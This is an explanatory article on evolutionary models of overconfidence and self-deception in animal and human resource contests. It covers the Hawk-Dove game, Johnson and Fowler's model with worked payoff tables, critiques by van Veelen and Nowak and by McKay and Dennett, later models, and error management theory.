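# Evolutionary models of overconfidence and self-deception in resource contests

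## Contests over a resource and what it means to be overconfident

Overconfidence is the belief that one is more capable, better placed or more accurate than one is. Biologists, economists, psychologists and scholars of war have asked whether evolution could favour it, and many of their models concern resource contests, in which two individuals want the same thing and may fight over it. Related theories deal with self-deception, which means holding a favourable false belief because of a bias in how one gathers, interprets or remembers evidence.

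Both literatures start from the puzzle of why overconfidence persists. An animal that overestimates its strength gets into fights it would have done better to avoid, which can wound it and take time and matings from it. An animal that judges its strength correctly avoids those fights but still enters the ones it will probably win. It should therefore leave more descendants, and natural selection should remove the inflated belief over generations. Yet Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, list wars, strikes, lawsuits and failed businesses among the outcomes researchers have blamed on overconfidence.

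In *The evolution of misbelief*, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) use the term "default presumption" for the orthodox view that true beliefs help an organism survive and reproduce, while false ones harm it. A false belief can still help by luck. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which a man would have survived a plane crash if he had got the departure time wrong and missed the flight. Such accidents don't count against the presumption, because selection acts on what happens reliably. The question is whether a false belief about one's own strength could reliably benefit an organism across many contests and generations.

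### Hawks, Doves and stability

Suppose two neighbours each believe they own the strip of ground between their houses. Each can drop the claim or press it. If only one presses, that neighbour gets the strip for nothing. If both do, they go to court and the loser pays the costs. Each neighbour's decision depends on how strong they think their case is compared with the other's, and on whether they expect the other to give way.

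Animals face the same choice over mates and territory. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but a buck does not attack when his opponent turns away and exposes his flank. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why such fights stop short of killing. They thought the usual explanation, that restraint is good for the species, was insufficient on its own, and looked for a reason restraint would benefit the individual buck.

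They treated a contest as a game with payoffs in fitness. A fitness payoff is the change in an animal's expected number of offspring from acting one way rather than another, regardless of how the animal feels about the result. A strategy is a rule for what to do in every situation the contest can produce. Types with higher payoffs become more common, so a rare new type invades when its payoff is higher than the residents'. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it.

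The simplest worked case is the Hawk-Dove game, which *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) set out in its familiar form. A Hawk escalates and fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove only displays, and leaves if its opponent escalates. Suppose the prize is worth 2, an injury is worth −4, and the two animals are equally strong. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gains 2 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves each win half the time, for an average of 1.

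| Payoff to | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A rare Hawk can invade a population of Doves because it earns 2 while the Doves earn 1. Doves can also invade a population of Hawks, who earn −1 against one another, because a rare Dove always retreats and earns 0. If a share *p* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3*p* on average and a Dove earns 1 − *p*. When a quarter are Hawks, Hawks earn 1.25 and Doves 0.75, so Hawks spread. When three quarters are Hawks, Hawks earn −0.25 and Doves 0.25, so Hawks decline. The shares stop changing when half the population are Hawks, because both types then earn 0.5.

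When the prize *V* is smaller than the loss from injury *D*, the stable share of Hawks is *V*/*D*. When *V* is at least as large as *D*, every animal escalates. A stable share of one half can mean either that half the animals always escalate or that every animal escalates half the time.

Let E(I, J) be the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J). Hawk, Dove and every mixture of them earn 0.5 against an opponent that escalates half the time, so the second condition determines whether this half-and-half strategy is stable. It earns −0.5 against a Hawk, where another Hawk earns −1, and 1.5 against a Dove, where another Dove earns 1. The half-and-half strategy does better against any newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind, so the newcomer dies out.

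A stable mixture is not necessarily good for the population. Everyone in this one earns 0.5, half of what an all-Dove population would earn. Stability also depends on which alternative strategies the modeller allows. Maynard Smith and Parker report that once animals can respond to what the opponent does, displaying first and escalating only in reply to escalation is stable, but so is a mixture of Hawks and bullies who run from anyone that hits back. Likewise, a claim that overconfidence is evolutionarily stable holds only against the alternatives in the model, and does not imply that overconfidence is good for the population.

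Whether all-out fighting succeeds depends heavily on the size of the prize relative to the harm from fighting. In Maynard Smith and Price's computer simulation, winning was worth 60 points and serious injury −100. Hawks, which fought all-out, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while a timid type called Mouse (the Dove came later) averaged 19.5 against Hawks. Retreating did little harm because the animals would have other chances to mate. If retreating unhurt is as bad as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life, the all-out fighter does best.

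### Where beliefs come in

In the Hawk-Dove game, the contestants are equally strong and each follows its rule whoever its opponent is, so beliefs play no part. Maynard Smith and Parker also let animals differ in fighting ability, which they call resource holding potential, and the result depends on what the animals know. If neither can tell which is stronger, the difference may decide the fight but can't affect the choice to fight. If both can tell, the difference usually settles the contest without a fight, most plausibly with the weaker animal leaving. Escalation occurs again when the information is imperfect. Overconfidence can make a difference here, because an animal has some idea of its relative strength and that idea may be wrong.

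With the earlier numbers, if an animal has a chance *w* of beating an opponent that will not back down, fighting is worth 2*w* − 4(1 − *w*) on average, which is positive only if *w* is above two thirds. An animal whose true chance is one half but who is convinced that it is three quarters expects to gain 0.5 from the fight, and actually loses 1 on average. An animal with an accurate belief would have backed down and got 0.

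Accurate beliefs serve an animal better against opponents that stand their ground, but an overconfident animal also claims the resource from opponents that yield, and gets 2 where a Dove would average 1. Over all its contests, it earns as much as a Hawk, and more than a Dove as long as fewer than half of its opponents escalate. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) bases its account of how overconfidence spreads on a related game with different payoffs. If neither side claims the resource, neither gets anything, and if both claim it, fighting lowers both sides' payoffs.

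An animal with accurate beliefs could make the same gain. If it knew that its chances in a fight were even and that most opponents retreat, it would escalate deliberately. Biased belief and biased action are therefore different, though they can look identical to an observer. McKay and Dennett give the example of crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are almost certain that nothing is coming, and nobody concludes from this that they believe a car is coming. They look because one might be, and failing to look when a car is coming is far worse than looking when the road is clear.

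Harmful errors don't necessarily favour boldness. Dennett had earlier imagined a beast deciding which rivals it can beat, and thought it would do better to be underconfident, listing as unbeatable some rivals it could in fact defeat. The consequences of error favour overconfidence only when the loss from trying and failing is small compared with the gain from success. Even then, it is unclear why evolution would install a false belief when a bolder rule for action would do. *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett's reply to critics, leaves this question open until someone can compare the demands that the two solutions place on a real nervous system.

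### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used one word for three different errors, and Moore and Healy separate them with a ten-question quiz.

- **Overestimation** is overrating one's own performance. A student thinks she got five answers right and got three.
- **Overplacement** is overrating one's rank against others. A student thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
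- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimates are right. Researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile, and the ranges people give contain the true figure less than half the time.

Overplacement matters most in a fight because the stronger claimant wins, so a claimant's strength matters only relative to her opponent's. She can misjudge who is stronger by overrating herself or by underrating her opponent. Johnson and Fowler use "overconfidence" only for the first error, as work on contests usually does. In this sense, an overconfident claimant overrates her capability, the strength that decides who wins if two claimants fight.

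Someone who is overprecise, meaning too sure of her estimate, will fight too readily when the estimate favours her and give up too readily when it doesn't.

Moore and Healy found that overestimating one's own score and overrating oneself against others, which they call overplacement, tend to occur under opposite conditions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. A laboratory finding that people overestimate their scores is therefore weak evidence that they would overrate themselves against a rival. Moreover, only about 5% of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found under the word "overconfidence" examined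 overplacement, although they found a further 146 articles under "better-than-average".

### From positive illusions to evolved false beliefs

The idea that a false view of oneself might benefit its holder came into psychology from the study of illness. Taylor (2011), in *Positive Illusions*, recalls that after working with breast cancer patients, she and Jonathon Brown looked for similar beliefs in people under no such threat. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, described three that seemed typical of ordinary thought: overly positive views of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. They argued that these illusions went with happiness and the ability to care about others, whereas many theorists had held that mental health requires an accurate view of reality. Colvin and Block disputed the claim, and Taylor and Brown (1994) defended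 it in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*.

That was a dispute about well-being, and a belief can make people happier without giving them more descendants. McKay and Dennett's review addressed the evolutionary question and set three conditions for an evolved false belief. It had to come from a mind in working order, it had to be a real belief and not merely a cautious or bold policy, and it had to bring the benefit itself, since otherwise it might be only a tolerable by-product of a useful system. For example, a smoke detector that errs towards false alarms is a good detector, but the false alarms are a by-product with no benefit of their own.

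Of the candidates, only positive illusions passed these tests. McKay and Dennett doubted that delusions are biologically useful, even when they are comforting. Biases that make people overrate dangers could just as well be policies for action as false beliefs. Belief in watchful gods looked more like a by-product of other mental habits. McKay and Dennett also knew of no direct evidence for the theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others.

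The supporting evidence mainly concerned health. In a study of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. This correlation is suggestive, but it can't rule out that some men accepted death because they could feel it coming. Illness also differs from a resource contest because recovery doesn't depend on whether a rival backs down.

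The case is weaker still for fighting strength, on McKay and Dennett's own reasoning. They expect evolution to favour flattering errors about subjective traits, where experience is unlikely to contradict the error harshly. Losing a fight does contradict it harshly. They also point out that a nervous system tends to correct for a steady distortion. People who wear inverting lenses, for example, move clumsily at first but adjust within days. An inflated view of one's strength would have to survive similar correction after repeated defeats. Commentators on their review disagreed, some doubting that even positive illusions are adaptive and others arguing that many more false beliefs are.

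A false belief could help its holder in a contest in three main ways. First, it could lead the holder to claim more, and so to win prizes from rivals who would have yielded to anyone who claimed them. This works even if nobody can see the belief, provided that the prizes are large enough to outweigh the extra defeats. Second, it could change how others behave. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that an animal gains by seeming recklessly violent, but that rivals will learn to discount the act if every animal puts it on, so a signal that is hard to fake is more useful. They suggested the dark fluid that runs down the face of a bull elephant in musth, a periodic state of aggression that other elephants avoid. Sincere conviction might work in a similar way, and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception hides the small signs that give a deceiver away. Third, it could make the holder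 try harder. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people who judged their abilities exactly would seldom fail, but would also never make the extra effort needed to exceed their usual performance. If the belief does improve performance in this way, it becomes a little less false.

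## Johnson and Fowler's model of how overconfidence spreads

Johnson and Fowler circulated their model in 2009 and published it in *Nature* in 2011. In the model, overconfidence helps individuals only by leading them to claim prizes that a rival would have yielded to anyone who claimed them. It does not make them stronger, increase their effort or intimidate rivals.

### The rules of the contest

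Two individuals meet over a resource worth *r* in fitness, and each either claims it or leaves it. If neither claims it, it goes unused. If only one does, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c* in fitness, and the one with the higher capability always takes the resource. Capability, written θ, varies between individuals.

Chance enters the model when two individuals assess each other, before any fight. An individual with true capability θ perceives its own capability as θ + *k*, where *k* is an inherited bias. It is overconfident if *k* is positive, underconfident if *k* is negative, and accurate about itself if *k* is zero. It perceives its opponent's capability with a random error that has no consistent bias. In the simplest version of the model, this error makes the opponent seem stronger by ε half the time and weaker by ε the other half. The individual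 claims the resource if it perceives itself as more capable than its opponent.

Suppose a stag with capability 10 meets one with capability 9.5, and each misjudges the other's capability by 1, equally likely to be too high or too low. Without bias, the stronger stag judges his rival to be 10.5 half the time and walks away from a contest he would have won. With a bias of 1, he rates himself at 11 and claims every time. The weaker stag, if unbiased, claims whenever he judges his rival to be 9.

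Only three outcomes change a contestant's fitness. It can fight and win, with probability p_W, fight and lose, with probability p_L, or take the resource unopposed, with probability p_O. Its expected fitness is

E(f) = p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O r

Against any given opponent, an individual with a larger *k* wins at least as many fights, loses at least as many, and takes at least as many prizes unopposed. Whether the extra claims are worth making depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of fighting, *r*/*c*, so doubling both makes no difference.

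### When overconfidence pays

Johnson and Fowler found that when errors are exactly +ε or −ε, the population evolves to a bias of *k* = ε if *r*/*c* is above 3/2 and to underconfidence if *r*/*c* is below 1/3. Between these values, it evolves to a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or to no bias if the errors are small.

The bias stops at ε because a larger one would only add claims against stronger opponents. An individual can overrate an opponent by at most ε, so overrating itself by ε is enough to make it claim against every weaker opponent. In a population where everyone has a bias of ε, stronger opponents always claim too, so each added claim would end in a lost fight.

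If one member of an unbiased population has a slightly higher *k* than the rest, its decision changes in two equally common situations. In the first, it is stronger than its rival by just under ε but has overrated the rival, so it now claims where it used to hold back. A rival that much weaker claims half the time, so the new claim is worth *r* − *c*/2 on average. In the second, it is weaker by just over ε but has underrated the rival. It now claims, and because the rival always claims too, it loses *c*. The extra confidence therefore raises its average payoff if *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, which gives the threshold of *r*/*c* above 3/2. Lowering *k* slightly also changes the decision in two equally common situations. It gives up a certain *r* in one and saves (*c* − *r*)/2 in the other, so it raises the average payoff only if *r*/*c* is below 1/3.

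Overconfident individuals (*k* = ε) and underconfident ones (*k* = −ε) earn the same when the overconfident make up a share (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*) of the population. This share is zero at *r*/*c* = 1/3, half at 0.8, two thirds at 1, where the prize equals the cost of a fight, and one at 3/2. As with Hawks and Doves, each type does better when it is rare, because overconfident individuals gain from rivals that hold back and underconfident ones gain by avoiding rivals that don't.

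In this middle range, the size of the errors matters because it affects how common close matches are relative to lopsided ones. A contestant that goes from no bias to *k* = ε gains from new claims against slightly weaker rivals and loses from new claims against much stronger ones. If errors are large, close matches are more common than lopsided ones, so the change can bring a net gain. If errors are tiny, the two kinds of match are about equally common, and an unbiased population can persist.

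For convenience, the simpler version of the model assumes that errors are always one of two sizes. Johnson and Fowler also gave the errors a normal distribution (the bell curve), so that small errors are common and large ones rare. Overconfidence then becomes advantageous near *r*/*c* = 0.7. The change is smaller than it looks, because overconfident individuals already form the majority above 0.8 in the simpler version.

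When *r*/*c* is 0.7, even the winner of a fight ends up worse off than if it had stayed away, because the prize is worth less than the fight costs. Overconfidence can still spread because some prizes go uncontested. Suppose an unbiased contestant makes a few more claims, and compare a rival that is weaker by some gap with one that is stronger by the same gap. Let *P* be the chance that the weaker of two contestants separated by that gap claims anyway, which is also the chance that the stronger one mistakenly holds back. The claim against the weaker rival is worth *r* − *cP*, and the claim against the stronger rival is worth *rP* − *c*(1 − *P*). Together they are worth *r*(1 + *P*) − *c*. *P* averages about a quarter when errors are small compared with real differences in capability, and approaches a half when they are large. Extra claims therefore become worthwhile somewhere between *r*/*c*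 = 0.8 and *r*/*c* = 0.67, with a lower threshold when rivals are harder to judge.

Overconfidence spreads even more easily in two variations of the model. With three contestants for one resource, Johnson and Fowler put the threshold at about 0.6. This is probably because an unbiased contestant with two rivals is less often convinced that it is the strongest, so more resources go unclaimed. When a fight harms the winner less than the loser, the threshold falls to about 0.45. This is a natural case for animals, since the loser often takes the worse wounds.

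### What it does to the population

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The errors are +1 or −1, and capability follows a normal distribution, scaled so that the gap between two randomly chosen contestants has a standard deviation of 1. The overconfident type has a *k* of 1. The payoffs below are calculated from the model's rules and are not Johnson and Fowler's figures.

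| Payoff to | Opponent is unbiased | Opponent is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.659 | 0.335 |
| Overconfident | 0.847 | 0.523 |

The overconfident type earns more than the unbiased type, whichever of the two it faces. A lone overconfident newcomer among unbiased residents earns 0.847 while they earn 0.659, so overconfidence spreads. Once overconfidence is common, an unbiased individual earns 0.335 while the majority earns 0.523, so unbiased individuals can't reinvade. Underconfident individuals can't invade either, since a contestant with a *k* of −1 would earn 0.403 in the overconfident population.

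Yet everyone now earns 0.523, about a fifth less than when everyone was unbiased. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by holding the false belief whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither held it.

Two unbiased contestants fight in 17% of their meetings, and in another 17% they both hold back and waste the prize. Two overconfident contestants never waste the prize, because the stronger one always claims it, but they fight in 48% of their meetings. Their average payoff is lower because the extra fights take away 0.31 per contestant, while avoiding wasted prizes adds only 0.17.

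Among unbiased rivals, the newcomer takes the prize unopposed in 41% of meetings, compared with 33% for an unbiased contestant. It wins a fight in 17% of meetings and loses a fight in 15%, compared with 9% each for the unbiased contestant. With a prize worth twice the cost of a fight, the extra wins and unopposed prizes easily outweigh the extra defeats.

The model predicts the most overconfidence, and the most conflict, where rivals are hardest to judge. If contestants could judge each other perfectly, a bias could only cause mistakes. As errors grow, an unbiased contestant more often gives up a prize it should have taken, and a larger bias is needed to prevent that, which is why the evolved bias is exactly ε. Larger errors also lead to more fighting. In the overconfident population, errors a tenth as large would reduce fights from 48% of meetings to 8%.

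Richer prizes also bring more fighting, although no contestant in the model considers the size of the prize. Prize size affects fighting only through selection, which determines how highly the survivors rate themselves. With the errors in this example, members of a population that has adapted to a ratio of 1/3 never fight. Members of the stable mixture at a ratio of 1 fight in about 27% of meetings, and this rises to 48% at ratios of 3/2 and above.

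The Hawk-Dove game is the extreme case, in which the bias *k* is infinite. A contestant with an infinitely positive *k* always claims the prize, like a Hawk, and one with an infinitely negative *k* never does, like a Dove. Unlike the Doves of the earlier game, two contestants that never claim leave the prize unclaimed. A contestant with a finite bias still responds to what it sees of its opponent, but leans toward or against claiming. In the worked example, a contestant that always claims would earn 0.261 in the overconfident population, half as much as the residents, because it also fights rivals that are plainly stronger.

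### What the contestants leave out

A contestant in this model decides whether to claim a prize only by judging which of the two looks stronger. A contestant that calculated fully would also consider the value of the prize, the damage from a fight and how likely the rival is to claim. In *Selection for positive illusions*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) describe the simple rule and the bias together as a shortcut to the decision that full calculation would recommend. The rule alone makes contestants too timid when prizes are valuable, which overconfidence corrects, and too bold when fights are damaging, which underconfidence corrects.

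Van Veelen and Nowak point out that an individual with accurate beliefs could behave identically by fighting opponents who seem slightly stronger. Overconfidence may therefore only substitute for a lower decision threshold, correcting a flaw that the model itself introduced. They left it to later studies to find out whether overconfidence or a lower threshold describes people better.

They also offered an explanation that doesn't involve a contest. Overconfidence might lower the average payoff but still produce the top performers. People who believe they are skilled at roulette tend to play more and lose money overall, but the biggest winners will be people who played a lot. If only the few highest earners leave descendants, selection favours the belief. Johnson and Fowler's result doesn't rely on this, because the types in their model spread according to average payoff.

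Ignoring the stakes is harmful when they vary. If the prizes in the worked example shrank from twice the cost of a fight to a fifth of it, the overconfident population would go on claiming as before, and each member would lose 0.377 per meeting on average. Selection would reduce the bias over generations, but an animal that could see the size of the prize would adjust at once. Some evidence suggests that animals do adjust to the stakes. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a meta-analysis of animal contests, describes fig wasps whose males fight over females inside the fig. Losers rarely reproduce, and the males keep fighting even against stronger opponents, often to the death. Male damselflies that lose a mating site have other options. The meta-analysis treats such comparisons as indirect evidence because few data exist on the lifetime reproduction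 of winners and losers.

Johnson and his co-authors (2013), who place overconfidence in a wider theory of adaptive error, note that well-fed animals in safe surroundings should avoid risky decisions, while the threat of starvation can make such decisions worth taking. Johnson and Fowler's model does not include hunger, and a contestant's inherited *k* stays the same in good and bad seasons.

If animals can misjudge the value of a resource, it is no longer clear that the bias should be about their own strength. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* (2011) used a computer simulation in which animals could overrate or underrate the value of food, depending on how hungry they were. Selection favoured overrating it, either always or when hungry, and never favoured underrating it. Two animals that both declined to fight could each get food, so this result, unlike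 Johnson and Fowler's, doesn't depend on unclaimed resources going to waste. Overrating the food was favoured because it made animals readier to fight, and overrating oneself has the same effect in Johnson and Fowler's model. Models like these show selection for readiness to claim resources, but which belief produces that readiness, if any, depends on which belief the modeller allowed to vary.

The model also assumes that contestants compare themselves with their opponents, which many may not do. The same meta-analysis discusses why self-assessment is so prevalent among species with costly contests. An animal that relies on self-assessment decides how long to keep fighting from its own condition, without judging its rival. It could still overrate its own stamina, but there would be no error in judging the opponent for that bias to offset, so the argument for *k* = ε would no longer apply.

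Opponents in the model see a contestant's capability, with some error, but never its overconfidence, *k*. An overconfident contestant therefore looks exactly like an accurate one of the same strength. This strict condition makes the result more interesting, because overconfidence has to be advantageous without intimidating opponents. It also separates the model from Trivers's theory.

### Later models

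In *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, Gannon and Zhang (2020) relaxed the rigid rule for claiming, and the advantage of overconfidence partly disappeared. Everyone in their model has the same true chance of winning a fight, one half, and people differ only in what they believe their chance is. They choose the best action given that belief and how often others fight. In the paper's example, the winner gets 6, the loser gets 3, and fighting costs each side 2. Someone who stays out gets 3, whatever the other side does.

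If nobody can see how confident an opponent is, the population settles where six people in seven fight. Fighting and staying out then both earn 3 on average. People who think their chance of winning is better than even fight, and people who think it is worse stay out, so most of the population is overconfident. But someone with an accurate belief is indifferent between the two actions, and can earn the same 3 by fighting at random six times in seven. Gannon and Zhang acknowledge that accurate and overconfident players do equally well in this case. Their finding that at least two thirds of people are overconfident also assumes that no sizeable group holds exactly the accurate belief. So overconfidence survives here without eliminating accuracy. The same is true in the table above, where accurate contestants are limited to a rule that makes them fight too rarely given the value of the prize.

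Overconfidence regains its advantage when contestants can see each other's confidence. Anyone who believes their chance of winning is above two thirds will fight whatever the other side does, and accurate opponents who see this back down. At least three quarters of the population then hold beliefs that high. Gannon and Zhang also found that accurate players displace overconfident ones if misjudging one's own ability raises the cost of fighting in proportion to the square of the error. Johnson and Fowler's model has no such penalty, since overconfident contestants fight as well as they would with accurate beliefs. A person who skips training because they think they don't need it would be closer to Gannon and Zhang's case.

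The link between overconfidence and *r*/*c* does not hold in every version of the model. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) placed a version of the claiming game on a network where players copy the traits of more successful neighbours, can bluff about their strength, and risk punishment if a fight exposes the bluff. Changing *r*/*c* hardly altered the level of overconfidence. One possible reason is that their players judge a rival by the strength it displays, without the random error that sets the size of the bias in Johnson and Fowler's model. Because they made several changes at once, it is hard to say which one weakened the link.

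In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), overconfident states also came to predominate in a simulation of interstate conflict. *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players* (2018) applies biased self-evaluation to a cooperation game and examines what happens when everyone is biased in the same direction. These simulations can show that a mechanism works under stated rules, but not that it shaped any real species. A direct test would compare populations whose ancestors faced different ratios of prize to cost, or different levels of uncertainty about rivals, and check whether self-assessments differ in the direction the model predicts.

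More recent work in economics replaces the choice between claiming and leaving with a choice of how much effort to make. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies contests in which any number of players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is the impact of their own effort divided by the total impact of everyone's, so the stronger side is no longer certain to win. Earlier models of these contests represented overconfidence as underestimating one's own cost of effort or overestimating the rival's, which are mathematically equivalent. Because effort can vary, overconfidence can affect how hard a player fights as well as whether they fight. Johnson and Fowler's model doesn't allow for differences in how hard players fight, because each side bears the same fixed cost once both claim.

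## Whether a false belief can beat an accurate one with a lower threshold for acting

Van Veelen and Nowak pointed out that an accurate contestant with a lower threshold for claiming a resource could act just like an overconfident one. In 2013, *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* published an exchange on the issue.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) thought that explanations of overconfidence based on success in conflicts, or on deceiving others, still lacked something crucial. They distinguished two meanings of "bias". An outcome bias makes an animal act in ways that serve it poorly, while a cognitive bias distorts what the animal believes and can be optimal if it leads to the right actions.

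Given this distinction, van Veelen and Nowak's remark becomes an objection to the contest model. If an accurate contestant that takes the value of the prize into account earns at least as much as an overconfident one, the model explains bold action but not false belief.

### The same choices from an accurate belief

The derivation below checks this using only the model's rules. Except where noted, it does not come from Johnson and Fowler's paper.

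Suppose a contestant's true capability is 10, and everyone in the population misjudges rivals by exactly 1, either too high or too low. With a bias of *k* = 1, the contestant rates itself at 11 and claims the resource whenever the rival looks weaker than 11. An accurate contestant rates itself at 10, but it could make the same choices by claiming whenever the rival looks less than 1 stronger than itself.

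| How strong the rival looks | Overconfident, rates itself 11 | Accurate, allows for a deficit of up to 1 | Accurate, makes no allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | Claims | Claims | Claims |
| 10.5 | Claims | Claims | Holds back |
| 11.5 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

The overconfident contestant claims when θ + ε is greater than the rival's perceived capability. The accurate contestant with an allowance claims when the rival's perceived capability minus θ is less than ε, which is the same inequality rearranged. The two therefore make the same choices against every rival, for every size of prize and error, and earn the same payoffs, so neither can displace the other.

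The accurate contestant with no allowance earns less because it misses some claims that are worth making. Let Φ(*x*) be the proportion of meetings in which a contestant's true advantage over its rival is below *x*. In a population where everyone has *k* = ε, overconfidence adds the same two kinds of claim as it did among unbiased rivals:

- Against a weaker rival that the contestant has overrated, the claim is still worth *r* − *c*/2. The gap must be less than ε, which happens in Φ(ε) − ½ of meetings.
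- Against a stronger rival that the contestant has underrated, the claim still loses *c*. The gap must be between ε and 2ε, which happens in Φ(2ε) − Φ(ε) of meetings.

The contestant makes the relevant error half the time in both situations, so the halves cancel. The extra claims pay when

*r*/*c* > ½ + [Φ(2ε) − Φ(ε)] / [Φ(ε) − ½]

The right-hand side approaches 3/2 as errors become tiny and is about 0.90 when ε = 1. The same threshold follows from a general inequality in the supplement to *The Evolution of Overconfidence*. But the supplement's line for unbiased contestants omits the −½ from the denominator, which leads to the wrong conclusion that they can never invade when *r*/*c* is above 1. This error doesn't affect the paper's main result, which uses the stricter condition of 3/2.

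In the earlier worked example, where the prize is worth 2, a fight costs 1 and ε = 1, the extra claims are worth 0.188 per meeting, which is the overconfident type's entire lead over the unbiased type. An accurate contestant with an allowance of 1 gets the same 0.188.

In this version of the model, a contestant often doesn't need a taste for danger to claim against a rival that looks stronger. Suppose the rival looks stronger by 0.5. Since every error is exactly 1 in size, the contestant is actually either stronger by 0.5 or weaker by 1.5. Small gaps are more common than large ones, so the contestant has a 73% chance of being the stronger of the two, and claiming is worth 0.83 on average.

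Johnson and Fowler reached a different view of risk in their supplement, apparently through a slip. They gave the expected payoff of claiming against a rival that looks slightly stronger as *r*/4 − 3*c*/4, which is correct only if the contestant loses every fight. If the four combinations of the two sides' errors are equally likely, as the supplement assumes and as is nearly true for small errors, the contestant takes the prize unopposed in one, wins a fight in one and loses a fight in two, for an expected payoff of *r*/2 − 3*c*/4. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 1, the printed formula gives −0.25, which only a contestant that liked risk would accept, and the corrected one gives +0.25. The corrected payoff becomes positive above *r*/*c* = 3/2, the same threshold as in the rest of the analysis, whereas the printed one becomes positive only above 3.

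In the worked example, an accurate contestant that calculated whether each claim was worthwhile could beat the overconfident residents. A rival that looks weaker by 0.8 is probably stronger by 0.2, for the same reason as before, and it will certainly claim. The calculating contestant would therefore leave the prize alone whenever a rival looked between about 0.2 and 1 weaker. It would average 0.597 per meeting, against 0.523 for the residents. This advantage comes from the artificial assumption that errors have only two sizes. If errors follow a bell curve, a rival that looks weaker is always a better prospect than one that looks stronger, so a single cut-off is the best possible rule. The calculating contestant can then only tie with contestants whose bias is the right size.

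### Error management theory

Smoke detectors are made sensitive enough to give some false alarms because missing a fire is far worse. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies this reasoning to the mind, developing what Martie Haselton and David Buss had named error management theory. When the evidence is uncertain and one kind of error does more damage than the other, selection should favour making the less harmful error more often, because this reduces the total damage even though it may increase the total number of errors.

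Their example is an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass, where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of fitness, and staying near a snake can lose 50. The animal should compare how likely a snake is to produce such a shape with how likely a stick is to produce it. It should move away when the ratio of the first probability to the second is above 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so it should flee even when a stick is about five times as likely as a snake to produce the shape. Because sticks are also more common, a shape at this threshold has only a 2% chance of being a snake.

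The same theory predicts that people will be bold where failure does little harm and success is valuable. "The Paranoid Optimist" takes its title from the idea that people should be paranoid about hazards and optimistic about opportunities. Haselton and Nettle count positive illusions about oneself among the optimistic biases. The theory also predicts boldness in a contest over a rich prize, since giving up a prize one could have had is worse than losing a fight.

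But the snake example doesn't require a false belief. An animal that correctly put the chance of a snake at 2% would move away, because a 2% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. This is easy to miss because Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." On that definition, an animal that flees at 2% believes that there is a snake, and Johnson and Fowler's accurate contestant becomes overconfident as soon as it makes an allowance. The theory therefore predicts biased beliefs only because it counts biased actions as beliefs.

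### Why behaviour does not reveal belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, tried to rescue the theory by separating biased behaviour from biased belief. They say behaviour has an interesting bias when one kind of error outnumbers another, and beliefs have one when they depart systematically from those of a Bayesian, who revises probabilities by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

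One of their examples is a man approaching women in a bar. Suppose he knows that 2% of them would welcome him, and a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that even a 1% chance of being welcomed would make approaching worthwhile. He approaches every woman and gets slapped 98% of the time. His behaviour is extremely lopsided even though his beliefs are accurate. He also has no outcome bias in Marshall and colleagues' sense, since he does what serves him best.

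How confident an agent must be before acting depends on how bad it is to fail to act when it should, relative to acting when it shouldn't. McKay and Efferson call this ratio *z*. An agent that always takes the better option should act once its belief that acting is right exceeds 1/(1 + *z*). This threshold is a half if the two errors are equally bad, a quarter if failing to act is three times as bad as acting wrongly, and a tenth if it is nine times as bad. In the earlier contest, with a prize of 2 and an injury of −4, *z* is a half, so the threshold is two-thirds.

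McKay and Efferson also asked how strong a belief must be for an agent with noisy choices to avoid the costlier error 90% of the time. In the case they plot, their formula gives a minimum belief of 0.87 when the errors are equally costly, 0.29 when one is five times as costly, and 0.08 when it is twenty times as costly. Most of the drop occurs by the time one error is five times as costly, so a modest difference in costs can produce strongly lopsided behaviour without distorted beliefs.

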